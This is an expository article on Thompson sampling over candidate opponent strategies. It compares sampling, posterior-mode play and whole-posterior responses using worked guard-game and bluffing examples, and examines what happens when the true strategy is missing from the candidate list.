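# Thompson sampling over candidate opponent strategies, and what happens when the true strategy is missing

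## Inferring an opponent's strategy from a list of candidates

Opponent modelling means predicting what another player will do from their past behaviour and choosing one's own moves accordingly. In one common version, the player doing the modelling, called the agent, lists a finite number of strategies its opponent might be using. This list is the candidate set. The agent gives each candidate a probability and revises the probabilities as play goes on. The revised probabilities are called the posterior. Thompson sampling is one way to choose moves using the posterior. The agent draws a single candidate at random, in proportion to the posterior probabilities, and plays whatever does best against that candidate.

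The opponent's strategy may not be on the list, in which case every candidate the agent can draw is wrong. How much this hurts the agent's performance depends on the game, the opponent, and how the agent uses its posterior to choose moves.

### Origins

Before the sampling rule was used in games, William R. Thompson proposed it in 1933 for clinical trials comparing two treatments, where every patient who receives a treatment also provides evidence about how well it works. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) reports that the rule received little attention in the academic literature for decades, although several people rediscovered it independently. Its standard setting is the multi-armed bandit, in which a gambler faces a row of slot machines with unknown payout rates, pulls one lever at a time, and learns nothing directly about the others.

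The idea of a list of candidates comes from game theory. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, analysed games whose players do not know one another's payoffs, such as two firms that compete on price without knowing each other's costs. Each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other's costs to be, on what it expects the other to expect about its own, and so on. Harsanyi avoided this infinite regress by supposing that chance picks each player from a population of possible "types". A type fixes a player's payoffs and beliefs. Each player knows its own type, and all players know the probabilities with which chance picks the types.

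Later work on artificial agents kept Harsanyi's types but dropped much of the knowledge his players share. In *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015) treat a type as a complete way of behaving, which they consider consistent with Harsanyi's definition, and they do not assume that the agent knows the true types or their probabilities. An expert in the game, or a program working from past data, has to guess the list of types. Harsanyi's players maximise expected payoff over all the possible types at once, whereas Thompson's rule acts on a single draw from the probabilities.

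### The guard game

In a repeated game, the same players face the same choices every round, and each can respond to the history, which is the record of earlier rounds. A strategy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action after every possible history. "Go left with probability 0.7 every round" and "copy the other player's last action" are both strategies. A program that learns and changes its behavior during play also counts, because its next action depends only on the history and perhaps some randomness.

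Each night in the guard game, the agent guards one of two gates, Left or Right, and an intruder comes to one of them. The agent scores 1 if the intruder comes to the gate it is guarding and 0 otherwise. In the morning the agent sees which gate the intruder used, even if it was guarding the other one. This makes the game easier than a bandit problem, since the agent learns just as much whichever gate it guards. The candidate set has two members. Candidate A comes Left with probability 0.7 each night, whatever has happened before, and candidate B comes Left with probability 0.3.

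A best response to an opponent's strategy is the action or strategy with the highest expected payoff against it. The best response to A is to guard Left and the best response to B is to guard Right, each of which earns 0.7 a night on average. Neither candidate reacts to the guard, so the agent can work out its best response one night at a time. Against an opponent who does react, a move that raises tonight's payoff may lower tomorrow's, so the agent has to plan ahead. For this reason, *A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2013) combines beliefs about types with a standard technique for planning over future rounds.

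Regret is the payoff an agent loses compared with a stated benchmark. In *Scalable Opponent Strategy Estimation in Imperfect-Information Games*, Nguyen, Seo and Wang (2026) use the best response to the opponent's true strategy as the benchmark. If the intruder is A, an agent that always guards Right earns 0.3 a night instead of 0.7, so its regret grows by 0.4 a night and reaches 40 after a hundred nights. This regret is linear because the loss per round does not shrink. If the agent had made the mistake for only the first ten nights, its regret would have stopped at 4.

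The agent's regret depends heavily on the benchmark. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, Chen and Qian, 2026) compares the agent with the single action that has the highest true expected reward. If the intruder strictly alternates between Left and Right each night, guarding the same gate every night earns an average of 0.5 a night, while a guard who had worked out the pattern would earn 1. An agent that always guards Left therefore has essentially no regret against the best fixed action, but earns 0.5 a night less than the best response.

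Another benchmark, equilibrium play, requires no knowledge of the opponent. Suppose the guard game is zero-sum, so the intruder loses whatever the agent gains. In a zero-sum game, equilibrium play is the strategy with the highest payoff guaranteed against every opponent. If the agent guards Left with probability p, it earns p on average against an intruder who always comes Left and 1 − p against one who always comes Right. The guaranteed payoff is the smaller of these, which is largest at p = 0.5. By tossing a fair coin each night, the agent earns 0.5 on average against any intruder, even one who knows about the coin. Against A, however, it would have earned 0.7 by guarding Left.

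### Updating the probabilities

Bayes' rule tells the agent how to revise its list. It starts with a prior, the probability it gives each candidate before seeing any play. After some rounds, the posterior weight of a candidate is its prior weight times the product of the probabilities that the candidate gave to each move the opponent actually made. The agent then divides by the total so that the weights sum to one. In symbols, for a candidate c,

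P(c | history) = P(c) × L(c) / Σ P(c′) × L(c′)

where L(c) is the product just described and the sum runs over every candidate c′ in the set. Each probability in the product takes into account the history up to that move, so the rule works just as well for candidates that learn or retaliate.

Sometimes the agent sees only part of what happened. When an opponent folds in poker, for example, the agent doesn't see the cards behind the opponent's decisions. *Bayes' Bluff* (Southey, Bowling and colleagues, 2005) handles this by adding up the probability of the observed betting over all the cards the opponent could have held. This problem does not arise in the guard game.

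With two candidates, the rule is easiest to follow as odds. Suppose the agent starts with even odds between A and B, and the intruder comes Left. Left has probability 0.7 under A and 0.3 under B, so the odds on A are multiplied by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33, and the probability of A rises to 0.70. If the intruder comes Right the next night, the odds are divided by the same factor and return to even. The odds depend only on the number of Lefts minus the number of Rights, not on the order of the moves.

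Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The log odds of A over B are the natural logarithm of A's probability divided by B's, and each observation changes them by a log-likelihood ratio:

new log odds = old log odds + ln(probability A gave the move / probability B gave the move)

In the guard game every Left adds ln(0.7/0.3), about 0.85, and every Right takes the same amount away.

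| Net Lefts seen | Odds on A | Log odds | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.43 | −0.85 | 0.30 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 2.33 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 5.44 | 1.69 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 12.7 | 2.54 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 29.6 | 3.39 | 0.97 |

Four net Lefts therefore make the agent about 97% sure of A. If the intruder really is A, the net count rises by an average of 0.4 a night, so it takes ten nights on average to reach four. The prior sets only the starting log odds. An agent that began 90% sure of B would start at about −2.2 and would need three net Lefts before it thought A was more likely.

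### How badly a candidate fits

The size of an average step in this walk has a name. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, of a candidate from the truth is the average log-likelihood by which the candidate predicts worse than the true distribution does. For two outcomes, if the intruder truly comes Left with probability q and the candidate's figure is p, it equals

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

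The divergence is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise. If the candidate assigns zero probability to an event that can happen, the divergence is infinite, and the candidate's posterior weight falls to zero permanently the first time that event occurs.

If an intruder comes Left with probability 0.6, the formula gives 0.6 ln(0.6/0.7) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.3), about 0.023, for candidate A. For candidate B it gives 0.6 ln(0.6/0.3) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.7), about 0.192. Both candidates are wrong, but B is wrong by much more. The difference, 0.169, equals the average nightly rise in the log odds of A over B. Multiplying a net 0.2 Lefts a night by the step size of 0.847 gives the same number. Dai and colleagues derive the same identity for bandits, where the average step can also depend on which action the agent takes. The formula measures how well a candidate predicts, but an agent also needs to know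 whether the best response to that candidate is any good, and the formula can't show this because it contains no payoffs.

### When the true strategy is missing

If the opponent's true strategy is not in the candidate set, it is a missing strategy, and the agent's model is misspecified. A list that contains only intruders who come Left with probability 0.7 or 0.3 is missing the one who comes Left with probability 0.6 and the one who alternates between the gates. Less obviously, it is also missing an intruder who tosses a fair coin every night to decide whether to behave like A or like B. Even odds on A and B mean that the agent is unsure whether the intruder is A on every night or B on every night, not that the intruder switches between them. Nguyen and colleagues stress that list-based methods usually treat each member as a hypothesis about one fixed strategy, and can fail when no single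 member closely matches the opponent.

A finite list leaves out almost every possible strategy, because the probability of coming Left can be any number between 0 and 1, and strategies can also depend on the history. Albrecht and colleagues describe the method as picking out a few points in an infinite space of behaviours. Many of these omissions are harmless. Guarding Left is the best response both to A and to an intruder who comes Left with probability 0.6, so an agent that settles on A against this intruder loses nothing by having the wrong probability. The alternating intruder is a worse case, because switching gates every night is not the best response to any candidate on the list.

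Much of the literature assumes that the true strategy is among the candidates. *Reasoning about Hypothetical Agent Behaviours and their Parameters* (2019), for instance, gives the agent a finite set of types and stipulates that it includes the true one. A milder condition from game theory, called a grain of truth, requires only that the prior give the opponent's actual strategy positive probability. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy cite a 1993 theorem by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer that, under conditions of this kind, a Bayesian player's predictions of future play eventually become correct, whatever strategy that player follows.

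If the true strategy is missing from the list, Bayes' rule still produces normal-looking probabilities. A strategy with zero prior weight keeps zero weight however much evidence supports it, and the weights of the listed candidates still sum to one. If the alternating intruder starts at Left, the agent's probability for A goes 0.50, 0.70, 0.50, 0.70 and so on, which looks like ordinary uncertainty between two candidates. The survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) describes this as a general weakness of reasoning from a list. According to the survey, the method allows fast adaptation if the list includes the true type or a similar one, but the beliefs alone cannot reveal that the list is wrong.

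### Four ways of acting

Suppose the agent has seen one net Left and gives A a probability of 0.70. Southey and colleagues distinguish three ways of using such a posterior. Thompson sampling draws one candidate from the posterior and plays the best response to it, so tonight the agent guards Left with probability 0.70 and Right with probability 0.30. Posterior-mode play, also known as the MAP (maximum a posteriori) response, plays the best response to the most probable candidate, so the agent guards Left. The whole-posterior response, or Bayesian best response, maximises expected payoff averaged over all candidates, weighted by the posterior. The averaged chance of a Left is 0.70 × 0.7 + 0.30 × 0.3 = 0.58, so the agent again guards Left. A fourth option, equilibrium play, does not use the list and guards each gate half the time. Southey and colleagues regard it as pessimistic because it prepares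 for a perfect opponent when most real ones have weaknesses to exploit.

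## The case for sampling one candidate and playing against it

Thompson sampling sometimes makes the agent respond to a candidate that it considers unlikely, which lowers its expected payoff for that round. The argument for accepting this loss is that the agent needs to explore. In many games, it can learn some facts about an opponent only by making a move that looks bad at the time.

### The algorithm

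The agent starts with a prior over the candidate set and then repeats four steps:

1. Update the posterior with the opponent's latest moves.
2. Draw one candidate at random from the posterior.
3. Work out the best response to that candidate, as if it were certainly the true strategy.
4. Play that response for a set period, observe what the opponent does, and return to step 1.

The agent then takes each action with probability equal to the posterior probability that the action is best, so the method is also called probability matching. The agent draws a strategy, not a predicted move, and Russo and colleagues warn that people often confuse the two. If the agent in the guard game were certain of A, Thompson sampling would always guard Left, whereas an agent that drew a predicted move and went to that gate would guard Right on 30% of nights.

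The method takes little computation because the agent solves only one problem per draw. *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling* (Osband, Van Roy and Russo, 2013) contrasts this with attempts to approximate the Bayes-optimal plan, which accounts for how the agent's beliefs might change after every possible future observation. The candidate set can itself be a sample. Southey and colleagues could not list every poker strategy, so they drew a batch from the prior, computed the posterior probability of each, and then drew one to play against.

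In the guard game, sampling only lowers the agent's expected payoff. When the agent gives A a probability of 0.70, the chance of a Left is 0.58. Sampling then earns 0.70 × 0.58 + 0.30 × 0.42 = 0.532 on average that night, while always guarding Left earns 0.58. The agent learns nothing extra by guarding Right, and sampling is useful only in a game where the agent's choice determines what it observes.

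### The bluffing example

Suppose an opponent in a simple card game bets every round. The agent can fold, which loses 1 and leaves the opponent's cards hidden, or call, which reveals them. Calling loses 2 to a strong hand and wins 2 from a weak one. The candidate set contains an honest bettor, whose hand is always strong, and a bluffer, whose hand is always weak. The agent gives the honest bettor a prior probability of 0.8 and the bluffer 0.2. Since both candidates bet every round, the bets don't distinguish them, and only a call can change the posterior.

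Posterior-mode play folds, because folding is the best response to the honest bettor. The agent then sees nothing new, so its probabilities don't change and it folds in every later round. The whole-posterior response also folds if it looks only one round ahead, since calling earns 0.8 × (−2) + 0.2 × 2 = −1.2 on average and folding earns −1. Against a bluffer, the agent loses 1 each round when it could win 2, so its regret grows by 3 a round, or 0.6 a round averaged over the prior.

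Each round, a sampling agent draws the bluffer with probability 0.2 and calls if it does. The first call reveals the opponent's type. If the opponent is honest, the agent loses 1 more by calling than it would have by folding, and it folds from then on. If the opponent is a bluffer, the agent folds four times on average before its first call, for an expected regret of 12. Its total expected regret is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 12 = 3.2, however long the game lasts.

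A planner that accounts for the value of information does better still. It calls in the first round, which gives a regret of 1 against an honest bettor and 0 against a bluffer, so its expected regret is 0.8. This is better than folding every round if the game lasts at least two rounds.

| Rounds played | Regret from always folding | Regret from Thompson sampling | Regret from calling at once |
|---|---|---|---|
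| 1 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 1.15 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 6.00 | 2.86 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 60.00 | 3.20 | 0.80 |

Sampling is slow here because each fold leaves the agent where it started. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) analyses a two-candidate problem in which an agent that draws the wrong candidate also faces the same decision at the next step. The planner avoids the delay only by looking ahead, which takes one line of arithmetic in this game. In general, though, finding the exact Bayes-optimal policy is intractable even for tiny problems, according to *Better Optimism By Bayes* (Guez, Silver and Dayan, 2014).

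Posterior-mode play can get stuck in much the same way in larger problems. Southey and colleagues note that an agent that keeps responding to one strategy may never fully explore its opponent. Russo and colleagues describe a bandit with three actions. The agent has tried the first two a thousand times each, with success rates of about 0.6 and 0.4. It has tried the third only a few times and expects a rate of about 0.4. An agent that always takes the best-looking action will probably never try the third again. Sampling chooses the three actions with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18, respectively, so it still tries the third, which might be the best, and almost never tries the second, which it already knows is worse than the first. An agent that explored uniformly at random would try the second and third equally often.

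### How long to keep a draw

The agent can draw a new candidate before every move or keep each one for longer. The choice matters when the agent must make several moves in a row before it learns anything.

Suppose the bluffing game had three rounds of betting per hand, and the agent saw the opponent's cards only if it called all three times. An agent that redraws before each decision calls all three times with probability 0.2³ = 0.008, so on average it waits 125 hands to see the cards. An agent that keeps one draw for the whole hand calls throughout with probability 0.2, so on average it waits five. Southey and colleagues keep each response for a whole hand of poker.

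Guez and colleagues give a starker example. An agent stands in the middle of a corridor with a reward at one end, and it considers both ends equally likely. If it redraws at every step, it walks randomly and takes about x² steps on average to reach an end x steps away. If it keeps its first draw, it takes x steps. When the ends are ten steps away, that is 100 steps on average against 10. The gap is much larger in a test problem of size N from *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017). Methods that explore one step at a time need on the order of 2^N attempts to learn the best policy, while an agent that keeps a draw for a whole attempt needs at most 2N on average. For N = 20, that is roughly a million attempts against 40.

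If the game is divided into hands or episodes, it is natural to keep each draw for one of them. Otherwise the agent needs a rule for when to redraw. Osband and colleagues suggest redrawing once the number of visits to any combination of situation and action has doubled, and *Learning Unknown Markov Decision Processes* (2017) limits how fast the time between redraws can grow. In *Thompson Sampling Algorithm for Stochastic Games* (2026), each player keeps its first draw for at least one unit of time, then redraws once a measure of its posterior uncertainty has halved, or after two units at the latest.

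Keeping a draw too long can also hurt performance. In a variant of the corridor task, Guez and colleagues start the agent one step from the left end. The sensible plan is to check the near end first, but an agent that commits to a draw sets off for the far end half the time. If it values later rewards less than earlier ones, its expected payoff falls towards half that of the sensible plan as the corridor gets longer. Guez and colleagues also tested commitment on a task in which an agent decides which mushrooms to eat, some of them poisonous. The agent learns from every mushroom it eats, and keeping a draw for many steps did worse than redrawing at each step because the agent was slower to react to what it had just learned. A draw should therefore last about as long as a plan takes to produce evidence.

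### Regret guarantees when the true strategy is on the list

*A Broader View of Thompson Sampling* (2025) calls Thompson sampling a heuristic. The method's theoretical support comes mostly from upper bounds on its regret, which is the reward it loses compared with an agent that knows the opponent's true strategy. Many of these bounds are on Bayesian regret, which averages regret over all the opponents the agent might face, weighted by the prior.

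The central step in the argument of Osband and colleagues is short. Let c be the true strategy and d the candidate the agent draws. Write V(x, y) for the payoff that the best response to y earns against x. The agent's regret is

V(c, c) − V(c, d)

The first term is hard to handle because the agent does not know c. But if the prior correctly describes how likely each opponent is, then c and d have the same probability distribution given everything the agent has seen. V(c, c) and V(d, d) therefore have the same average, and the average regret equals the average of

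V(d, d) − V(c, d)

This is the payoff the drawn candidate predicts for the agent's response, minus the payoff the response actually earns. The agent can keep losing only while it overestimates the payoff of its current play, and playing that way produces the data that correct the estimate.

In the bluffing example, the agent predicts −1 when it folds and gets −1. When it draws the bluffer and calls, it predicts +2, but gets −2 if the opponent is honest. This disappointment of 4 can happen only once, and only if the opponent is honest, so the expected total is 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, as before.

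*Prior-free and prior-dependent regret bounds for Thompson Sampling* (Bubeck and Liu, 2013) proves that in bandits with payoffs between 0 and 1, Thompson sampling's Bayesian regret over n rounds with K actions is at most 14√(nK), whatever the prior. It also shows that no algorithm could improve on this bound by more than a constant factor for every prior. With two actions and a million rounds, the bound is about 19,800, or 0.02 a round. For 392 rounds or fewer, it is uninformative because it is at least as large as the most the agent could lose.

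Many opponents remember earlier rounds, which a bandit model does not account for. Osband and colleagues cover Markov decision processes, in which what happens next depends only on the current state and the agent's action. An opponent that remembers only the last few rounds fits this description, with its memory as the state. If S is the number of states, A the number of actions, τ the length of an episode and T the total time, regret grows no faster than τS√(AT), apart from logarithmic factors. *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?* (Osband and Van Roy, 2016) reduces the factor S to √S. In a game with two actions each, an opponent that remembers the last three rounds has 64 states, so the bound shrinks by a factor of eight. Both results assume that every episode starts afresh, so they do not cover an opponent that reacts to what happened in earlier episodes.

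Simulations fit the theory. Osband and colleagues compared sampling with an algorithm that explores by assuming the best environment still consistent with its data. In one test, an agent had to swim against a current through six states to reach a large reward. Sampling had a total regret of about 69 over 10,000 steps, and the optimistic algorithm about 1,260.

*Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) points out that a good average is compatible with a bad result against one particular opponent. Osband and colleagues partly address this by showing that regret per round still goes to zero in probability if the true environment has positive prior probability, which is the grain of truth condition again. But their bound gets worse as that prior probability gets smaller.

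*On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling* (Liu and Li, 2015) analyzes how regret depends on the prior probability p of the truth. It covers the case of two candidates and two actions, and assumes that no single observation can shift the odds by more than a fixed factor. The worst-case regret is of order √(T/p) when p is small, and of order √((1 − p)T) when p is close to 1. Reducing p from 0.5 to 0.005 therefore raises the worst-case regret about tenfold. The bluffing example doesn't meet the paper's assumption, because one call settles which candidate is true, but it is also sensitive to the prior. Against a true bluffer, sampling loses 3(1 − p)/p on average before it calls, which is 12 when p is 0.2 and 297 when p is 0.01.

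Liu and Li's proof also shows why a sampling agent rarely discards the true candidate by accident. They prove that the expected value of 1/p after the next observation equals its present value, where p is the true candidate's posterior probability. If the intruder in the guard game is A and the odds are even, 1/p starts at 1/0.5 = 2. It becomes 1/0.7 after a Left and 1/0.3 after a Right, so its expected value is 0.7 × (1/0.7) + 0.3 × (1/0.3) = 2. A positive quantity with a constant average cannot often become very large, so the chance that p ever falls to a tenth of its starting value is at most one in ten.

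### Optimal play in the long run

*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) drops the assumptions about episodes and limited memory. The agent faces an unknown environment, which is everything that determines its observations and rewards and can include an opponent that reacts to the whole history. The true environment must belong to a finite or countably infinite list and have positive prior probability. The agent discounts rewards, so later ones count for less.

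The agent draws an environment, follows the optimal policy for it over one effective horizon, and then draws again. The effective horizon is the number of steps that contain nearly all of the discounted value. For example, if each reward counts for 90% of the one before, 22 steps contain just over 90% of the value. Leike and colleagues prove that the expected gap between the agent's future payoff and the best possible future payoff goes to zero, which they call asymptotic optimality in mean.

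In outline, the proof first shows that the posterior weights settle down and that the weight of the truth does not go to zero. Any other environment that keeps some weight must then predict nearly the same things as the truth about the play that the agent actually sees. Since the agent keeps drawing each surviving environment and following its optimal policy, the predictions must also agree about what happens under those policies. In the earlier notation, this gives

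V(c, c) ≈ V(d, c) ≤ V(d, d) ≈ V(c, d)

The two approximate equalities hold because c and d make nearly the same predictions. The inequality holds because nothing does better against d than the best response to d. So the best response to the draw does nearly as well against the truth as the best response to the truth.

A Bayes-optimal planner may never reach this point, because it may never try the policy that would reveal its mistake. Suppose the bluffing game repeats forever, with a discount of 0.9 per round and a prior probability p that the opponent is a bluffer. Compared with folding forever, calling at once loses 1 if the opponent is honest and gains 30 in discounted payoff if it is a bluffer. The planner calls only if 30p is greater than 1 − p, which means p must exceed about 0.032. If p is 0.02, it folds forever, even against a bluffer. A sampling agent that redraws each round makes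 its first call in round 50 on average and plays correctly from then on.

The planner is right to fold given its prior, under which the sampling agent's exploration lowers expected discounted payoff by about 0.06. Asymptotic optimality is about finding the truth eventually, while Bayes-optimality is about doing well on average from the start.

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, give a more extreme example using matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. Neither player knows the rules in advance, and each player's prior gives high probability to earning nothing forever if it departs from a particular routine. One player repeats heads, heads, tails, and the other always plays heads. Either could win every round by adjusting to the other, but keeping to the routine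 is Bayes-optimal given each player's prior, so neither ever changes. Sampling agents explore enough to overcome such priors, and Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein use this fact to prove that several of them playing together approach an equilibrium.

### When mistakes are permanent

An agent can ruin its position and still be asymptotically optimal, because asymptotic optimality considers only what the agent can still earn from where it is now. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each earn 3 a round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A player who defects against a cooperator earns 5. Suppose the opponent cooperates until the agent first defects, and then defects forever. The agent's list of candidates contains this strategy and one that always cooperates.

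As long as the agent cooperates, both candidates predict the same behaviour, so its posterior does not change. Eventually it draws the unconditional cooperator, to which the best response is to defect. It gains 2 in that round but then earns 1 instead of 3 in every later round, so its regret is linear. The theorem still holds, because defecting is optimal after the first defection. If the unconditional cooperator has a probability of 0.1 and the discount is 0.9, a Bayes-optimal planner never defects. It avoids this loss through the same caution that makes it fold forever against a rare bluffer.

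To prove that regret is sublinear, meaning that average regret per round goes to zero, Leike, Lattimore and colleagues assume that the agent can recover from mistakes. They compare two agents, one that plays optimally from the start and one that plays as badly as possible until some time and then switches to optimal play. In a recoverable environment, the difference between what the two can expect to earn after the switch shrinks to zero as the switch happens later. The proof also requires the effective horizon to grow more slowly than time. A constant discount such as 0.9 meets this condition, but it makes recoverability very demanding, because the horizon stays the same length and the agent must be able to recover faster and faster.

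Neither result gives a rate, so we can't use them to work out how many rounds an agent will need. The agent may also keep making occasional mistakes forever. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues describe an infinite list of environments, each of which opens up a new opportunity at a different time. However long the agent has played, some of these opportunities remain untested, so it keeps checking for them, though less and less often.

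### Recent work on learning from another agent

Most of these guarantees treat the other player as part of an unknown environment. In *Bayesian Decision Making observing an Expert*, Jarne Ornia, Dyer and colleagues (2025) instead use another agent as a source of evidence. Their learner has a list of possible bandits and can watch an expert who knows which one is the true bandit. The learner sees the expert's results but not the actions that produced them. It multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability that the candidate's best action would have produced those results, then uses Thompson sampling as usual.

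The resulting regret bound is proportional to √(T(H − I)). H is the entropy of the best action, which measures how unsure the learner is about which action is best, and I is the average amount by which the expert's results reduce H. If 50 actions are equally likely to be best and the results narrow these down to five, the bound falls by 36%. If the best action produces the same distribution of results in every candidate bandit, the learner learns nothing about which action is best from watching the expert.

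Jarne Ornia and colleagues tested this with 500 candidate bandits of 50 actions each. When the candidates' best actions produced different results, a learner that had seen 2,000 of the expert's results had almost no regret from the start. They also tested learners that could use only one observation per round, either their own or the expert's. After 2,000 rounds, choosing the observation that would give more information about the best action had reduced regret per round by 12% and 8% compared with always using the same source. These gains depend on an honest expert. If an adversary supplies enough misleading results, the learner becomes confident of the wrong candidate and its regret grows linearly. Jarne Ornia and colleagues propose that the learner should infer the expert's policy along with the bandit, which makes the expert another agent to model.

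*CoupVisor* (2026) proposes sampling for Coup, a game in which players claim to hold hidden roles and others can challenge them. The program would sample θ, the probability that a claim is true, from its posterior and challenge if (1 − θ)G is greater than θL, where G is the gain from exposing a bluff and L is the loss from a mistaken challenge. The proposal is untested, but we can apply it to the bluffing game, with θ as the probability that a bet is honest. Calling a bluffer instead of folding gains 3, and calling an honest bettor loses 1, so the agent should call if θ is below 0.75. Suppose its posterior for θ is a beta distribution with parameters 4 and 1. The mean is 0.8, so an agent that acts on the mean folds. An agent that samples θ calls whenever it draws a value below 0.75, which happens with probability 0.75⁴, or about 0.32. Unlike the original two-candidate list, this version allows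 for an opponent that bluffs only some of the time.

*Bayesian Algorithms for Adversarial Online Learning* (2025) puts the prior on an adversary's whole strategy, including how its choices in different rounds depend on each other. It examines whether sampling from a prior that describes a strong adversary can guarantee low regret against every adversary. Other recent methods sample a game instead of an opponent. In *Bayesian Learning in Episodic Zero-Sum Games* (2026), each player samples the unknown rules and payoffs from its posterior at the start of an episode, computes an equilibrium of that game, and plays its part of the equilibrium until the episode ends. *Thompson Sampling for Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2026) uses a similar method for a table of payoffs, which the learner resamples every round. Because these methods play an equilibrium instead of a best response, they do not try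 to exploit a particular opponent's weaknesses.

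## The case for playing against the likeliest candidate, or against all of them at once

Thompson sampling gives up some expected reward to explore whenever it draws an unlikely candidate. If the agent has little to learn from exploring, it can get more reward by always responding to the most probable candidate, or to all the candidates at once, weighted by their probabilities.

### The appeal of the most probable candidate

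Posterior-mode play takes very little computation. The agent needs a new response only when a different candidate becomes the most likely, and it can prepare a response to every candidate before the game starts. Similar methods are used in ad hoc teamwork, where an agent has to work with unfamiliar teammates without prior agreement. The agent in *RecBayes* (2025) has to identify the most likely combination of team and task and act accordingly. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (2022) notes that choosing among ready-made policies can handle very large or continuous problems where searching a tree of possible futures may work poorly. Planning over types is more suitable when the agent is likely to meet a new combination of teammates.

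Exploration also has drawbacks that a regret bound doesn't measure. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, point out that when a system experiments on its users, the current user bears the risk and later users get most of the benefit. Experimenting also makes the system harder to build, and an online platform can't force people to try a product they don't want. An algorithm that always acts on the best-fitting model avoids these problems.

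Once the posterior has concentrated, posterior-mode play loses very little in any one round. Suppose the leading candidate has weight w, and the best and worst payoffs differ by R. Posterior-mode play is the best response to the leading candidate, so another action can do better only against the remaining candidates, whose total weight is 1 − w. The expected loss is therefore at most (1 − w)R. After four net Lefts in the guard game, w is 0.97 and R is 1, so the expected loss is at most 0.03 a night.

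The posterior can concentrate quickly. Southey and colleagues gave their poker programs 1,000 candidates, and in matches against an equilibrium player one candidate dominated the posterior in fewer than 20 hands, though this doesn't show that the candidate was right. From then on, the three ways of using the posterior were almost identical, because a sampling agent nearly always drew the leading candidate, and the weighted average consisted almost entirely of it.

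Responding to a single candidate may also produce more coherent play. Southey and colleagues found that the whole-posterior response did substantially worse than the other two against a learning opponent. They suggest that the posterior stayed spread out and that the surviving candidates called for very different responses, so the agent never settled on a focused strategy. They draw no firm conclusion, because their model assumes an opponent that doesn't change.

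### When posterior-mode play gets stuck

An agent that folds forever in the bluffing example never learns that it should call. Slivkins and colleagues work out exactly when this kind of trap exists for an agent that acts on the model with the highest likelihood, which is the same as posterior-mode play with an even prior. They assume that the list of candidate models is finite and includes the true one.

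The agent can get stuck on a wrong candidate that they call a decoy. The best response to a decoy is not the best response to the true strategy, but while the agent plays it, the decoy correctly predicts everything the agent sees and earns. If the opponent is a bluffer, the honest bettor is a decoy, because the two look the same to an agent that folds. The bluffer is not a decoy when the opponent is honest, because the agent would call and discover its mistake. The original guard game has no decoys, because the agent sees the intruder's gate every morning, whatever the agent does.

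Without a decoy, expected regret grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of rounds. Whenever the agent plays a suboptimal response, the candidate it is relying on predicts the results worse than the truth does, by at least a fixed KL divergence. That candidate's likelihood keeps falling relative to the truth's until the agent abandons it. A decoy's likelihood doesn't fall this way, because its KL divergence from the truth is zero when the agent plays the best response to it. Unlucky early data can then lead the agent to the decoy and keep it there forever. This has a positive, though possibly very small, probability, so expected regret is linear. The theorem assumes that no observation is possible under one candidate and impossible under another. The bluffing example breaks this assumption, but an agent can get stuck there in the same way.

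Slivkins and colleagues find decoys in almost all instances of several standard bandit problems, including those in which an action's payoff is a linear function of its features. They also show that practically any sensible algorithm succeeds when there are no decoys. Posterior-mode play is therefore reliable mainly in games where the agent doesn't need to explore deliberately.

### The middle post

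Southey and colleagues warn of another danger, unrelated to exploration. If the posterior has several peaks, meaning that several quite different candidates are all fairly probable, the best response to any one of them may be a poor choice overall.

Suppose, for example, that the guard game also has a middle post, where an agent catches the intruder 60% of the time, whichever gate the intruder uses. The candidates are now an intruder who always comes Left, which has probability 0.55, and one who always comes Right, which has probability 0.45.

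| Way of responding | What the agent does | Probability of a catch |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior-mode play | Guards Left | 0.55 |
| Thompson sampling | Guards Left 55% of the time, Right 45% | 0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505 |
| Whole-posterior response | Takes the middle post | 0.60 |

The middle post is the best choice, but neither posterior-mode play nor sampling can ever choose it, because both pick one candidate and act as if it were certainly true. Guarding the side the intruder always comes from, whether Left or Right, catches the intruder every time. The middle post is therefore not the best response to either candidate, and is worth taking only because the agent doesn't know which one it faces.

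The agent has to average the payoffs, not the responses. *RecBayes* describes an earlier method by Ribeiro and colleagues that prepares a best response to each candidate and mixes them in proportion to the posterior. The method uses the whole posterior, but it chooses each action with the same probability as an agent that draws a new candidate before every move. Like that agent, it would catch the intruder with probability 0.505 and would never take the middle post.

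With these two candidates, the first night shows which one is right, so hedging helps only on that night. Hedging helps a little longer with the original candidates, A and B, who come Left with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. The middle post is then the best choice while the chance of a Left is between 0.4 and 0.6.

| Net Lefts seen | Probability of A | Posterior-mode play | Thompson sampling | Whole-posterior response |
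|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.67 |

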